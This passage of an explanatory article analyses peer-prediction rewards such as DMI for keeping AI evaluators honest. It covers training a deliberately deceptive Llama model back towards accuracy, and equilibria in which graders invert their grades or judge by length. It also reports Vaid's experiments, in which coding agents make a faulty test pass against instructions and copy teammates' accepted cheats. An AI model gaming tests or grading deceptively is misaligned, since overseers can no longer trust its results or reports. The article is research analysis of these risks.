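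Honesty remains a dominant strategy under DMI when evaluators share errors, but less accurate evaluators can earn more than more accurate ones. Suppose half of all items are good. Graders A and B are right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, while C is right 90% of the time and errs independently. With four items, A and B each earn an average of 0.25 from being compared with each other and 0.058 from being compared with C, for a total of 0.31. C earns an average of 0.058 from each of its two comparisons, for a total of 0.12. If C could recognise which items A and B get wrong, it would earn 0.5 by copying their mistakes.

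### Learning from the scores

The most direct evidence that peer scores can make a model more truthful comes from a training experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to the same question, using a method that makes the model more likely to give the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The scores came from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge. It had little effect on a Llama model that had not been made deceptive.

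It's impressive that such a small expert could do this without an answer key, but the setting favoured honesty. The scored answers came from four copies of the model, three of which had instructions to be honest, and the researchers collected all the answers before training began. The model was therefore learning a best reply to a fixed and mostly honest group, which is the case where the theorem predicts honesty. The experiment doesn't show what happens when every participant is learning at once and the whole group could drift towards another equilibrium.

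Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let several evaluators adjust to one another in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model generates answers, and three discriminator models label each answer correct or incorrect. All have about 7 billion parameters. The discriminators are meant to come from different base models, although two of the three are built on Qwen. Each discriminator's reward is the sum of its DMI scores against the other two. Over ten rounds with batches of eight questions, an algorithm shifts each discriminator's probabilities towards labels with higher rewards, without changing the model's weights. A majority vote decides the final label.

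The table shows accuracy on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), in per cent.

| | ARC-Challenge before | ARC-Challenge after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek model built on Qwen | 57.2 | 86.2 | 42.4 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 59.8 | 86.0 | 46.2 | 68.7 |
| Majority vote | 70.7 | 87.0 | 50.8 | 70.7 |

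The best of the four baselines reached 78.0% on ARC-Challenge and 60.0% on MMLU. One of the four was an earlier game that rewards a generator and a single discriminator for agreeing.

Most of the improvement came from the two weaker discriminators, which rose by 22 to 29 points and ended up level with the strongest. The strongest also improved, by 2 to 5 points, so the group did more than copy its best member. All three started with sincere but often mistaken verdicts, and the game moved those verdicts closer together. Because none had been lying, the result is evidence that they could pool what they knew, but it provides little evidence about whether DMI would make a dishonest evaluator honest. Chen and colleagues also don't report results for the same three discriminators under a simple reward for agreement, so it's unclear how much of the gain is due to DMI.

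Pooling judgments works only if the individual judgments contain some information. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 9.2% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

### Does the starting point matter?

Chen and colleagues also prove two results about learning. First, each discriminator's total regret, the reward it gives up compared with the best fixed strategy, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Second, they prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that the strategies themselves converge and not just their averages. The strategies converge to a unique, truthful Nash equilibrium.

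Besides the honest equilibrium, DMI has others in which evaluators invert their grades or give uninformative ones, so honesty can be the unique equilibrium only within some neighbourhood. The theory keeps every strategy close to a truthful reference strategy and assumes that the reward is concave there, so it already assumes that evaluators are nearly honest.

The concavity assumption doesn't seem to hold even near honest reporting. The expected DMI reward is proportional to (x − y)², where x and y are again the chances of saying "pass" after seeing a pass and after seeing a fail. This function is convex, since raising x − y from 0.9 to 1 adds more to the reward than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. The proof doesn't show that learning reaches honest reporting, though it may well do so.

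The outcome also depends on the starting point, because the same reward pushes an evaluator towards honesty when x is above y and towards inverting every grade when x is below y. If one evaluator starts with x above y and another starts with x below y, the first ends up grading honestly, the second ends up inverting its grades, and both receive the maximum reward.

Low regret doesn't guarantee honesty. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) prove that for any mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports, some learning rules have vanishing regret but never lead to truthful reporting. In their proof, two graders follow a prearranged sequence of passes and fails, regardless of the items they are grading.

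They also have a more encouraging result for Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism. Suppose two pass/fail graders choose between honesty, inversion, always passing and always failing based on the rewards each option has earned so far. Under certain conditions on the learning rule, the graders are sure to end up both honest or both inverting, so uninformative grading dies out. Graders that have earned a lot from honesty choose it more often and so earn still more from it. Early luck or a head start can determine which of the two outcomes they reach.

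Feng and colleagues give their graders only those four options, but real models have others, such as grading by length. Suppose the signals are as in the usual pass/fail example, half of all answers are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Each grader judges a share q of the items by quality and the rest by length. Under DMI, the determinant is 0.15 when both graders use quality and 0.25 when both use length. A grader then gains by relying more on quality only if its peer's q satisfies 0.15q > 0.25(1 − q), which means q must be above 62.5%. Two graders that start by judging 65% of items by quality drift towards using quality alone, while two that start at 60% drift towards using length alone. A designer who trains models on this reward would need to know, for every cue the models might share, whether they start above or below the threshold for that cue.

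### Dishonesty that spreads

A group that starts out honest could still become dishonest if its members copy one dishonest peer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems where one of the visible tests was faulty and no correct solution could pass it. They had instructions not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task that couldn't be completed. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

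When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

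These experiments don't directly test any of the mechanisms above, because the agents weren't grading one another and had no peer-prediction rewards. But they cast doubt on the assumption that a model responds only to its own incentives. The tests accepted the same code whether or not a teammate had cheated. Seeing the cheat may have taught the agents a method, and Vaid argues that it also acted as permission. Part of the effect came from stating the acceptance rule. Among single agents with an empty record, 44% cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 6% of team agents with an empty record who weren't told this.

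Under a mechanism with a tipping point, this kind of copying could tip a group into cheating even if every member started out honest. Under spot checks, no evaluator's reward depends on its peers, so a cheating peer doesn't change anyone's best response, but the results suggest that models might still copy it.

Models differed a great deal, though, and most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, but only 12 did when an honest teammate had posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

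The copying also depended on what the agents could see. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Peer-prediction mechanisms already require evaluators to report without communicating, and Vaid's results are another reason to hide each evaluator's grades from the others, including rejected grades. Hiding grades wouldn't protect evaluators whose developers later train them on the group's accepted work, and Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a training set have a lasting effect.
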